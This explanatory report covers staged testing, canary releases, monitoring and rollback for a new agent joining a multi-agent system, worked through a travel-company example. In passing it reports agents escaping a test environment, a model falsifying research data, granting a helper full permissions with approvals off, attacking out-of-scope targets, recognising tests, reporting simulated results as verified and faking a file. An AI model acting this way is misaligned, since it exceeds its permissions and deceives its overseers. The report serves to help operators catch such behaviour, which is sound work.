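Safety tests of single agents can rank the same models very differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. These covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. Agreement among the four rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Four unrelated rankings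 would average 0.25. A new agent's place in one safety ranking is therefore a poor reason to admit it. Li and colleagues add that no single-agent test can predict collusion or cascading errors.

### Four stages of testing

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, with the potential harm from a failure increasing gradually. For a new agent, that means testing it alone, then with the existing agents, and then with real inputs. Tests that need few resources can then catch the obvious faults before more demanding tests begin.

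#### The newcomer alone

The operator gives the new agent its real instructions, tools and permissions, and uses scripted messages in place of the other agents. This test can catch weaknesses that don't depend on another agent, such as spending money without approval.

An agent's instructions can affect how safely it acts, so testing it with one set of instructions may not predict how it will behave when deployed with another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, reports how instructions affected models working in simulated workplace software. OpenAI gave the models ambiguous tasks designed to cause mistakes. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had an unauthorised transaction rate of 38.0%, which fell to 7.4% when the model also received a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

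Scripted messages contain only the misunderstandings that their author thought of. They also can't change in response to what the newcomer does.

#### The newcomer with each incumbent

Testers can apply cross-play to the actual system by pairing the new agent with each existing agent. Both agents should play the roles they will have in practice. The existing agent should start with a copy of its real memory, because with a blank memory it would lack the settled habits that could conflict with the new agent's behavior. The test cases should include some inputs that can be read in two ways with different results, such as the date 03/04, which can mean March 4 or April 3.

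Testing agents in pairs can reveal mismatched formats, missing fields and poor opening messages, but it misses failures that occur only when a third agent is involved. For example, a booking agent may work well with an approval agent, and separately with a payment agent, yet change a hotel after it has been approved. Only a test with all three agents can check whether the company paid for what it approved.

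#### The full system in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the system in which agents can act without real consequences. The travel company would copy all its agents, connect them to a simulated bank and simulated hotels, and let them process requests for many rounds. This can reveal endless resubmissions, flooded queues and gradual changes in the agents' conventions.

The length of a test matters because agents' behavior changes as their working text grows. Li and colleagues report that software that condenses this text can silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They also cite research in which refusal rates shifted by 30–70% once the text exceeded 100,000 tokens. A sandbox run of twenty requests might end long before either problem appears, so the operator should continue the test until the software has condensed the agents' working text at least once.

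The sandbox should also simulate difficult conditions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that adds noisy data, delays and broken tools, and tests whether the software will exceed its permissions. Running the same tasks without the new agent provides the baseline that Reid and colleagues recommend. Without that baseline, the company can't know whether the new agent caused a failure or the old system would have failed anyway.

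A sandbox must also keep the agents being tested from getting out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly. It now monitors all tool use by Astra models, including during training and evaluation, and alerts staff who can stop the work.

Even a well-built sandbox contains only the hotels and customers its designers thought to include. If another company owns some of the agents, the operator may have to test with substitutes, and the results depend on how closely those substitutes resemble the real agents.

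#### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new agent sees live inputs and decides what to do, but nobody uses its outputs. The booking agent, for example, would receive a copy of each approved request and choose a hotel, and the software would record the choice without making a reservation. The agent's tools need to be checked for side effects, because even a search can have them if a website holds a room for anyone who looks at it.

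Live inputs include odd requests and delays that no designer thought to simulate. When Qin and colleagues tested new software for a simulated robot arm, 60% of detections came from the sandbox and 40% from shadow running. Only shadow running revealed versions that retried too often when inputs arrived with realistic timing. The experiment's "live" inputs were also simulated, so the split could be quite different in an office.

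Shadow running has a serious gap when agents interact, because the incumbents never react to the newcomer. If the shadow booking agent chooses a different hotel, the payment agent doesn't receive that booking, and the next live message is about the hotel that was actually booked. The operator can judge each decision but can't follow its consequences, so shadow running complements the sandbox but can't replace it.

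Companies can also test a new model on records of past use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use, removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model write a replacement, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged 34 serious cases for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user had asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions, in effect adding an agent to the system with far more power than the job required. Because each test covered a single turn, it could not show what the helper would have done next.

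### Choosing which groups to test

Testing every group soon becomes impossible. A newcomer that joins 10 incumbents creates 10 new pairs and 45 new groups of three. Counting groups of every size, there are

2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

that contain the newcomer and at least one incumbent. Each incumbent is either in the group or out of it, which gives 2¹⁰ possibilities, and the formula subtracts the one in which the newcomer is alone. At 300 runs per group, the operator would need 306,900 runs. With 20 incumbents the number of groups rises to 1,048,575.

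A test of the full system can miss a dangerous combination of agents, because the combination may seldom arise or another agent may hide the problem by correcting the error. Some smaller groups are therefore worth testing separately. To find them, the operator can list the outcomes it could not undo, identify the agents with permission to cause them, and trace every route by which the new agent's output could reach those agents, including shared files. The operator can then list the limited resources the new agent will use and the other agents that depend on them.

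Suppose the travel company has grown to ten agents before the booking agent joins. Its list might begin like this:

| Incumbents to test with the booking agent | What connects them | Possible result | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and payment agents | Requests that lead to spending | The company pays for a trip that nobody approved | Highest |
| Request and expenses agents | Access to passport and card details | Private data reaches the wrong hotel | High |
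| Conference and training agents | One travel budget | Early bookings leave no money for an urgent trip | Medium |
| Newsletter agent | A calendar that it can only read | The newsletter prints a wrong date | Covered by the full-system test |

The operator should still test a few groups chosen at random, because its map may miss a link, such as the software store that OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages.

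### What clean runs prove

Suppose the booking agent, the approval agent and the payment agent complete 300 runs without a failure. If each run has the same chance *p* of failing and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The company can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. After *n* clean runs, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. At 1,000 bookings a week, a 1% failure rate would mean about ten failures a week. The company may be able to tolerate ten misspelt names a week, but not ten payments to fraudsters.

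OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would miss this behaviour about 60% of the time.

#### Runs that are not independent

The bound is weaker when agents interact because runs often share a history. Suppose the 300 requests came from 30 sandbox sessions of ten requests each, and the agents settled on a date format at the start of each session. All ten requests in a session would succeed if the agents chose the same format and fail if they chose different ones. The company then has 30 independent results instead of 300, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. Restarting the system more often, with fresh copies of the incumbents' memories, would give better evidence than adding requests to the same sessions.

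If developers adjust the new agent after each failure and rerun the same 300 cases until it passes them all, the clean result partly reflects their knowledge of those cases. The calculation applies only to new cases that the developers did not use to make adjustments.

#### Conditions that change

The bound also holds only under the conditions tested. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the rate was 30 times lower, at 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

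Live systems also change in less visible ways. If one live request in ten is of a kind that the tests left out, and the agents mishandle half of those, the overall failure rate is 5%, even if the agents never fail on the kinds that were tested. The existing agents also gather new memories, suppliers change their websites, and a vendor may replace a model. A clean test result from March is therefore weaker evidence in June.

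### Whether the test measures the right thing

Repeating a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues make *validity* central to testing. A valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, gives consistent results and matches what happens in the real world. Because the behaviour of language models is still poorly understood, they advise operators to raise validity gradually by combining evidence from simulations, records of real use, comparisons with a baseline and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. These methods have different weaknesses, so agreement among them is more convincing than a high score on any one.

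Reid and colleagues add in their 2026 report that in many settings, whether an agent succeeds consistently over repeated trials matters more than whether it can succeed at all. Small changes in wording can also alter what a language model does. The travel company should therefore run the same booking request several times and also try it in different words, since running a hundred different requests once each would not reveal this inconsistency. Reid and colleagues also describe the evaluation of multi-agent systems as a gap that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

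#### Agents that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the agent recognises it and behaves better than it would in real use. The 2025 report focused on unreliable agents because most risks to organisations then came from models that weren't capable enough, but it also advised operators to follow research on strategic deception, and that advice has become more pressing. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was either aligned or misaligned.

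Realistic inputs reduce this problem but don't remove it. In OpenAI's replay of old coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra improved only because it was behaving well for the testers. But Astra may have recognised some tests without mentioning it in its reasoning, and OpenAI also found that it had become better at controlling what it writes there.

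An agent that recognises the sandbox could tell the others in its group and so affect every later run in the session. A useful check is to compare the newcomer's choices in the sandbox with those it makes on similar requests in shadow running. If it asks for confirmation much more often in the sandbox, the operator should not rely on the sandbox result.

### Treating a new model as a new agent

An operator that replaces the model inside an existing agent should repeat these tests, even if the agent keeps its name, instructions and permissions. A version number doesn't reliably show how much has changed. Qin and colleagues cite research in which about a third of software library releases introduced breaking changes despite their version labels.

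If one update replaces the model in three of the travel company's agents, the company should test the new versions together. If the update reaches the agents on different days, the company also needs to test the mix of old and new versions. Knight Capital's servers were running such a mix when they failed. Where a vendor can change a model without notice, running a small fixed set of tests every day could at least reveal that something has changed.

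#### Four compatibility checks

Qin and colleagues propose four checks before an upgrade. In the travel company, they would work as follows:

- **Interface:** Can the other agents still send requests to the new version and read its replies?
- **Policy:** Do the existing rules and permissions cover everything the new version can do?
- **Behaviour:** How do its success rate, speed, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries compare with those of the old version?
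- **Recovery:** If it fails, can the company still detect the failure, stop the agent safely and return to the old version?

The behaviour check can reject a version that completes more tasks. In one of the paper's examples, an upgraded robot skill grips objects more successfully but uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check. Each grip stays within the force limit, so a monitor that checks one action at a time detects no problem. The comparison with the old version reveals more anomalies, and the procedure for undoing a failed grip no longer works because it relied on the alignment check.

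The researchers tested the process on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They ran 15 trials with six rounds of upgrades and compared three policies. The table gives the results of the final round.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Activated upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour | Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original software | 65.5% | No upgrades | 10.2% |
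| Install every upgrade at once | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Check upgrades first | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

Checking upgrades before installing them made the system much safer, but the completion rate rose much less. Installing every upgrade raised it by 7.4 percentage points over the original software, while checking first raised it by 1.9. The results varied a good deal between trials, and the difference in completion rate between the two upgrade policies was not statistically significant.

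In a separate screening test, the checks accepted all 18 sound upgrades and blocked 18 of 24 faulty ones. The other six were only slightly faulty (one kind raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, when the limit was 0.05), and the process left them to shadow running and later monitoring. With the settings used in another test, the process caught every faulty upgrade but also appears to have rejected more than half of the sound ones. Strict checks could therefore leave a company with old software that has its own faults.

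The researchers planted the faults themselves, using types that matched their four checks, and the robot had only one agent choosing among its skills. The experiment supports checking upgrades in stages, but it can't show how many faults the same checks would find in a system of several language-model agents, where a new version may be harmless until an existing agent responds to it.

#### Models that communicate without words

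Replacing an agent causes a more serious problem in experimental systems whose agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text. Exchanging states saves the time models spend writing and reading messages, but it requires a trained interface that converts one model's states into a form another model can use. In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the sending model while keeping the receiver and the interface unchanged.

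Across both receivers, the replacement preserved only 1.5–10% of the benefit of communication on mathematics problems and none in a text game about household tasks. One receiver's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 12.0% to 0.67%, close to the 0.5% it achieved without communication. In the game, its accuracy at predicting the next action fell from 23.6% to zero.

One proposed remedy puts a fixed third model, the Bridge, between sender and receiver, with one interface on each side. An operator that replaces the sender then needs a new interface only on the sender's side, and may already have one from another part of the system. With matching interfaces, accuracy averaged 14.8% in mathematics and 27.3% in the game over eight combinations of small models. These low scores are evidence that the idea can work, but they don't show that it is ready for use. The models in the replacement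 experiment had only about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

LatBridge also has a faster mode that builds the receiver's input from the text of the task, without the Bridge's usual processing of the sender's states. Average accuracy was as good as in the usual mode or better, so a high score doesn't prove that the receiver is using what the sender sent. A person can't read the states as they could a text message, but a tester could swap in the states from a different task and see whether the answer changes.

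### What developers test

Developers publish few multi-agent tests that could spare operators this work. In August 2026, Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation that Vending Bench Arena, the simulated business contest, was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among those tests. Capability tests measure how well agents do a job together, not whether they do it safely.

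OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published the following month, added two measures of unwanted communication between agents. The first used hacking tasks like those in the Hugging Face incident. In 43% of the records that OpenAI sampled from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model speculated about other agents and how to contact them. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. In the second test, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

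These tests address a real failure, but the board's messages were written in advance, so no other agent could reply, persist or change its approach. OpenAI also acknowledges that neither test covers agents working for the same user in the same coding software, although it had seen such agents communicate in internal tests. That setup is closer to an ordinary company's system than a hacking challenge is.

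The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that the card includes a test of whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, where programmers share code. thezvi also notes that the evaluator METR had tested an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Buyers should therefore check which version a published result describes. A system card can replace some of the operator's tests of the new agent alone, but none of the tests with the agents it will join, because no developer has access to a particular company's existing agents, with their memories and permissions.

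## Monitoring and containing an agent after it joins

Suppose the booking agent has passed every test the travel company could run and starts real work. The company can still limit the damage from anything the tests missed by giving the agent little work and few permissions at first, comparing the whole system with how it ran before, and keeping a way to remove the agent. Most advice on these steps rests on engineering practice and judgement, and researchers have measured the effects of only a few of them.

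### Measuring the system before entry

The travel company needs to measure the whole chain, because monitoring agents one at a time can miss harm when several of them each contribute a part. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues list what an operator can record, including agents' actions, messages, operating metrics such as response times, and progress on the task. The company might turn these into six weekly figures. Each figure can change for a harmless reason, so none is conclusive alone.

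| Measure | Possible warning sign | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | More travellers arrive to find the wrong room | A trade fair has filled the good hotels |
| Rejected handoffs | The payment agent returns bookings with missing details | A stricter form catches gaps that nobody noticed before |
| Messages per trip | Agents keep resending pending requests | More trips have several stops |
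| Resource use | The agents reach a website's request limit by noon | More staff are travelling |
| Agreement between agents | The approval agent stops questioning any booking | The newcomer has learned the travel policy |
| Human corrections | Staff change more bookings | Staff check a new agent more closely |

The company should start collecting these figures several weeks before the new agent arrives. Comparing the trips it books with those that still follow the old procedure is not enough, because both groups pass through the same approval and payment agents. If the new agent's messages slow the approval agent down, every trip takes longer and the two groups still look alike. The company would need figures from before the new agent joined to detect the delay.

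Figures from before the newcomer joined are also an imperfect baseline, because conditions change. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which covers models whose input data shifts over time, points out that conditions also shift during the comparison period. The AI Village's two fundraisers had the same problem. The company therefore needs both comparisons, one with the weeks before the newcomer joined and one with the trips it doesn't handle.

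It also has to record the newcomer's bookings separately from those made under the old procedure. If 2% of bookings go wrong under the old procedure and 20% of the newcomer's do, giving the newcomer 5% of bookings raises the overall error rate only to 2.9%, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation.

If staff use a language model to count misunderstandings in the logs, they should compare its judgments with their own again once the new agent is working. Reid and colleagues advise repeating this comparison whenever the tasks, the underlying models or the connections between agents change.

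### A small share of the work

Software companies often release a new version to a few users before everyone else, a practice called a canary release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting with 1–5% of the work while staff watch success, customer satisfaction, errors and how often the agent hands a conversation to a person. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5–10% for the first 24 to 48 hours, though both ranges are rules of thumb.

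Giving a new agent a small share of the work limits how many actions it can take before staff stop it. Suppose the booking agent would take 600 actions an hour at full load, counting every search, message and reservation, and staff need ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. It would take 100 actions in that time at full load, but only 5 if it handled 5% of the work.

The saving disappears if staff notice a fault only after a certain number of errors. If one action in 100 goes wrong and an alarm goes off after three errors, the agent takes about 300 actions before the alarm, which takes half an hour at full load and ten hours at 5%. Giving the agent a small share of the work therefore helps most with faults that staff discover after a delay, such as when a hotel complains the next morning. Limits on permissions help in both cases because they reduce the harm each action can do.

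The company also learns more slowly. At 1,000 bookings a week, a 5% share gives 20 bookings in two working days. If all 20 go well, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 14%. It would therefore learn very little from a 48-hour trial, even though that length suits a large consumer service.

Even if the newcomer handles only 5% of the trips, it can influence more than 5% of the system's work, because it sends messages to the same agents that handle every other trip, and whatever they store from those messages can affect the rest of their work. The company could give the newcomer separate copies of those agents, but then it wouldn't find out how the real ones react.

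### Permissions that the agent has to earn

The right form of trial also depends on what the agent can do. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers a small share of live work sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises. For one that can change records or start other processes, it suggests shadow running or human approval of each action. The booking agent spends money, so its first weeks might look like this:

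| Period | Share of trips | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | 5% | Draft bookings for staff to confirm | Staff correct no more than 2 of 100 drafts |
| Weeks 3–4 | 10% | Book refundable rooms up to a price limit | Every payment matches what the approval agent approved |
| Weeks 5–8 | 30% | Book refundable rooms and flights | The six system figures stay within their earlier range |
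| From week 9 | 100% | Book any trip, with staff confirming non-refundable ones | It returns to an earlier stage if the figures worsen |

The numbers are illustrative, and each operator has to choose its own based on how much harm it could tolerate. For the first condition, *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) defines the correction rate as the share of outputs in the period that a person had to correct. The agent earns each skill separately, and the periods used for promotion don't overlap.

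A low correction rate can also mean staff have stopped checking. Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend planting known errors among the items for review and counting how many the staff catch. If staff catch half of the planted errors and correct 2% of the real drafts, the true error rate is probably nearer 4%, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

An agent should be able to lose permissions as well. Under *Soei* (2026), a proposed scheme for coding agents, an agent drops a level automatically when a measure passes its limit, for example after a model upgrade. How soon the agent should get its permissions back is less clear. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) compares five policies on the same 100 simulated runs. Its proposed policy cut permissions as soon as an agent deteriorated and restored them sooner than a policy that treated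 loss and recovery alike. But it more often restored them while the agent's trust score was still below the threshold.

The existing agents may relax their own checks in the meantime. In the experiments in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents stopped paying to verify a teammate's work once it had a reliable record, and resumed after a failure. A booking agent that does well on simple trips could therefore face fewer checks by the time it gets difficult ones. For expensive trips, the company should set the checks according to how much harm an error could do, regardless of the agent's record.

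Changes to an agent's permissions also have to take effect while a task is under way. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only when negotiations began several days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Checking its authority again at each payment would have stopped it.

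Someone must also be able to stop the trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* calls for a stop condition written in advance and a named authority to act on it. At the travel company, for example, the person on duty could be allowed to suspend the booking agent after one unapproved payment, without first finding out why it happened.

### Handoffs that software can check

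In the Sydney conference example, the booking agent guessed the details that the chatbot had left out of its plain-text request. Reid and colleagues recommend a *structured handoff*, in which the sender fills in a form with fixed fields. If the airport and cabin fields are empty, the booking agent asks the chatbot to get the details from the contractor and doesn't book the flight until it has them.

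Software can reject an incomplete form before any model reads it, and can count the rejections. A form also makes faults easier to locate. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant whose early prototypes passed work between components as plain text, which made it hard to find where a failure began. After the developers defined the contents of each handoff, they could inspect the handoffs and roll back only the faulty component.

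Missing information is a good target for such checks because it is easy to overlook. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times and deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages in many of the runs. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% produced no immediate sign of trouble, but this rose to 76.2% when a message had lost part of its content. Checking for required fields should expose many of these cases.

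A complete form can still contain wrong values. If a chatbot wrongly guesses Melbourne as the departure airport, every field is filled in but the ticket is wrong. Agents from different organisations may also read the same field differently. A hotel's agent might treat a "deadline" as the last moment to confirm a room, while the booking agent treats it as the last moment to cancel.

Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures. They cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. That figure suggests that miscoordination is common, but it doesn't measure how many failures structured handoffs would prevent.

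### Checking the work between agents

Agents often have the evidence they need to catch an error but don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances it had received were simulated but still reported the results as verified.

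An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false information behind it, so the problem came back in another form. An operator who receives an alarm should find the false information and correct it wherever agents have stored it, as well as restarting the task.

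Wang and colleagues also estimated how many of the errors each safeguard could have caught: 74% for an independent judge that read the unused evidence, 67% for a clear statement of the task at the start, and 43% for rechecking beliefs against the outside world. These are estimates of what each safeguard could detect, because a Claude model classified the runs and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place.

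Checks are likely to help most early in the chain. In the runs Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reports that results improved, with modest overhead, when corrections were placed at the agents that a model predicted would spread the most error. The travel company could start by checking the request agent's output. Fixed rules can confirm that the return date follows the departure date and that the price is within a normal range, and a separate model can flag requests that seem implausible.

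The final check should compare the booking with the employee's own message. In 10 of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a manager agent had garbled the task or substituted a different one when passing it to its team. A verifier that saw only the manager's version could approve a result that fit that version but not the original request.

A monitor from a different model family is preferable because related models tend to share blind spots, but this is a limited defence. Reid and colleagues report that when o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up an imaginary contact list in the AI Village, Claude created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, even though the agents involved came from more than one company. Recording each file's creator and source might have helped more.

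#### How groups cope with a faulty member

Two studies measured how the layout of a group affects its ability to withstand faults. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each group introduce errors and measured the loss in performance on tasks such as coding and translation. Zhou and colleagues interfered with messages and left the agents alone. Their results seem to conflict:

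| Layout | Loss from one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Success despite message faults (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Flat, with agents exchanging messages as peers | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchy | 5.5% | 3.2% |

The chain did badly in both studies, but the hierarchy did best in one and no better than the chain in the other. The difference probably depends on whether the deciding agent has a second source. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the top agent saw several answers to the same problem, so it could compare a bad answer with others. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the flat layout gained nearly all its advantage at the handoff to the agent that verifies or decides, mainly when that agent could get the evidence by another route. Recovery failed when the same fault affected every route.

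The travel company's agents form a chain, the weak layout in both studies. The company could give the payment agent direct access to the approved request, so that it no longer depends entirely on what the booking agent sends. Adding a second payment agent would help much less, because both would receive the same wrong booking. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) makes this point about copies of the last agent in any chain.

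Better models may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that, on the same set of disrupted tasks, switching to the flat layout fixed 19.3–27.0% of failures, while switching the language model fixed 0.2–4.5%.

Huang and colleagues also tested two repairs: an extra agent that reviews messages and an instruction that lets every agent challenge what it receives. In the two most vulnerable systems, using both recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

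### What rollback cannot undo

If the booking agent fails its trial, the company will want to roll the system back to its earlier state. In the robot-arm simulation by Qin and colleagues, rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of attempts. Without monitoring after activation, that rate fell to an estimated 52%, and about 10% of activated upgrades led to unsafe behaviour, compared with none under the full process. Qin and colleagues calculated the estimates from recorded runs, and a partial rerun gave similar results. Rolling back a single robot arm is easier than rolling back a chain of agents, because no other agent has acted on the arm's output.

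Restoring an agent's own memory and settings often isn't enough to recover from a failure. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have failed in the same way again. Recovery would have been even harder if any of these runs had seriously affected outside systems, but none did.

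A payment is one such effect. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that goes back to a saved state from before a bank transfer and makes the transfer again. The model writes a new reference number, so the bank accepts the repeat as a new payment. The travel company could prevent this by keeping a list of paid invoices outside the agent's memory and having the payment software refuse any invoice already on it.

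*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether the operator can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for those it can't reverse. The company can cancel a refundable room and recover part of a fare, but it can't unsend an email that gave a traveller's passport number to the wrong hotel. Even cancelling the room is more complicated once other agents have acted on the booking. If the expenses agent has already reimbursed the employee, someone has to recover that money too.

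The existing agents may also keep what they learned from the newcomer after it leaves, as some did in the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues. The company can save the existing agents' memories before the newcomer arrives and restore them afterward, but this also deletes anything useful they learned in between, such as a hotel's change of address.

Labelling each stored item with its source would let operators repair an agent's memory more selectively. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside action to the stored records that justified it. If a record later proves false, the operator then knows which actions to correct. Tools for this seem scarce, since only 27 of the 435 works the paper surveyed offered any rollback mechanism.

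### What containment costs

Safeguards slow the system down. If the company holds every purchase for an hour so that staff can cancel it, the fare may rise or someone else may book the room. The company could limit the delay to non-refundable bookings, where the wait is more likely to be worthwhile.

Human review becomes unworkable as the newcomer's share of the work grows. At 5% of the work, the booking agent takes 30 actions an hour, which one reviewer can check in 15 minutes at 30 seconds each. At full load, the company would need five reviewers working without breaks. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the agents down, pause less important work or add reviewers. It can also let software handle low-stakes, reversible actions and have people review the rest.

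Close supervision can also make a trial misleading. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that it may hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. If staff quietly fill in missing airports during the first weeks, the company may discover only later that the agents never learned to ask for them. Staff should therefore record every such fix as a correction.

Removing the new agent can also cause failures. During the early stages, the old procedure still handles most trips and can take over the rest again. By week nine, the employees who knew that procedure may have moved to other work, and the payment agent may accept only the booking agent's forms. The developers of the conversational assistant kept their previous system available throughout the migration for this reason. The travel company could also keep its old procedure available, and could switch the booking agent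 off for an hour in a quiet week to find out what stops working.

In an emergency, the company may have to revoke the agent's access while trips are half booked, so staff need a list of unfinished trips that doesn't depend on the agent. They also need to stop any sub-agents it has started. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running unseen after the agent that created them has stopped, and suggest shutting them down automatically along with that agent and giving each a time limit.

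Removing only the agent may not be enough, just as removing only the new code made Knight Capital's losses worse. The travel company also has to reverse the changes it made for the agent, including the new forms, message routes and permissions of the remaining agents.

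## Who is accountable when the enlarged system fails

Removing a faulty agent doesn't recover money that the system has already sent to the wrong party. An agent has no money of its own, so the loss falls on a person or an organisation.

### A payment to the wrong hotel

The travel company might also have an invoice agent, bought from an outside vendor, that turns each booking into a payment order. For two years, staff entered each hotel's supplier number on a form. The new booking agent fills in the same form but enters the hotel's name, which the form also allows. It books a conference at the Harbour View in Sydney for €4,000 and writes "Harbour View". The company's records list two hotels with that name. The invoice agent picks the one it dealt with most recently, in Auckland, and the payment agent sends the money there. By the time anyone notices, the Auckland hotel has gone bankrupt,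 and the Sydney hotel is still owed €4,000.

No agent broke a rule, but any of the three could have prevented the loss. The booking agent could have entered the number, the invoice agent could have asked which hotel it meant, and the payment agent could have compared the account with the approved request.

The Sydney hotel has the easiest claim because its contract is with the travel company, which owes the price whichever agent made the mistake. The company can usually demand a mistaken payment back from the recipient, but a bankrupt hotel may return little of it. The company will then ask who else should share the loss.

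| Party | Argument for making it pay | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the booking agent's model | The model should have noticed that a name can be ambiguous | The message was valid, and the developer had never seen the company's list of hotels |
| Travel company, as operator | It connected the agents without testing them on two hotels with the same name | It relied on the supplier's description of what the invoice agent could handle |
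| Supplier of the invoice agent | Its agent chose between two matches without asking | Nobody told the supplier that names would replace numbers |
| Manager who approved the booking agent | The manager let it start without a joint test | The company's procedure didn't require one |

The travel company will probably bear most of the loss, because it was the only party that knew both agents and could have tested them together. Its claim against the supplier depends on their contract. If the supplier promised that the invoice agent would flag any doubtful payee, the company has a good case, but a promise only to process valid forms helps it much less. Its claim against the model's developer is weaker than its claim against the supplier, especially if the terms of service limit the developer's liability. The company would mainly deal with the manager internally, since employers are generally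 liable to outsiders for mistakes that employees make at work. The manager would be in a worse position if the company required a joint test and the manager skipped it.

The company therefore has to find out which agent caused the failure and, separately, settle who is accountable for it. Complete logs could show exactly how the invoice agent chose Auckland, but the contract might still not specify who pays for the error. A contract could also make the supplier cover every payment to a wrong payee, even if nobody ever found the cause.

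### Finding the cause

Finding the cause of a failure is hard if the record has gaps, or if it is complete but nobody can tell which step was decisive. Reid and colleagues add a third case, *diffuse causation*, in which several reasonable actions together cause the harm, so there is no single culprit for better records to reveal. One example is the booking agent that kept resubmitting a pending request and the approval agent that kept restarting its check.

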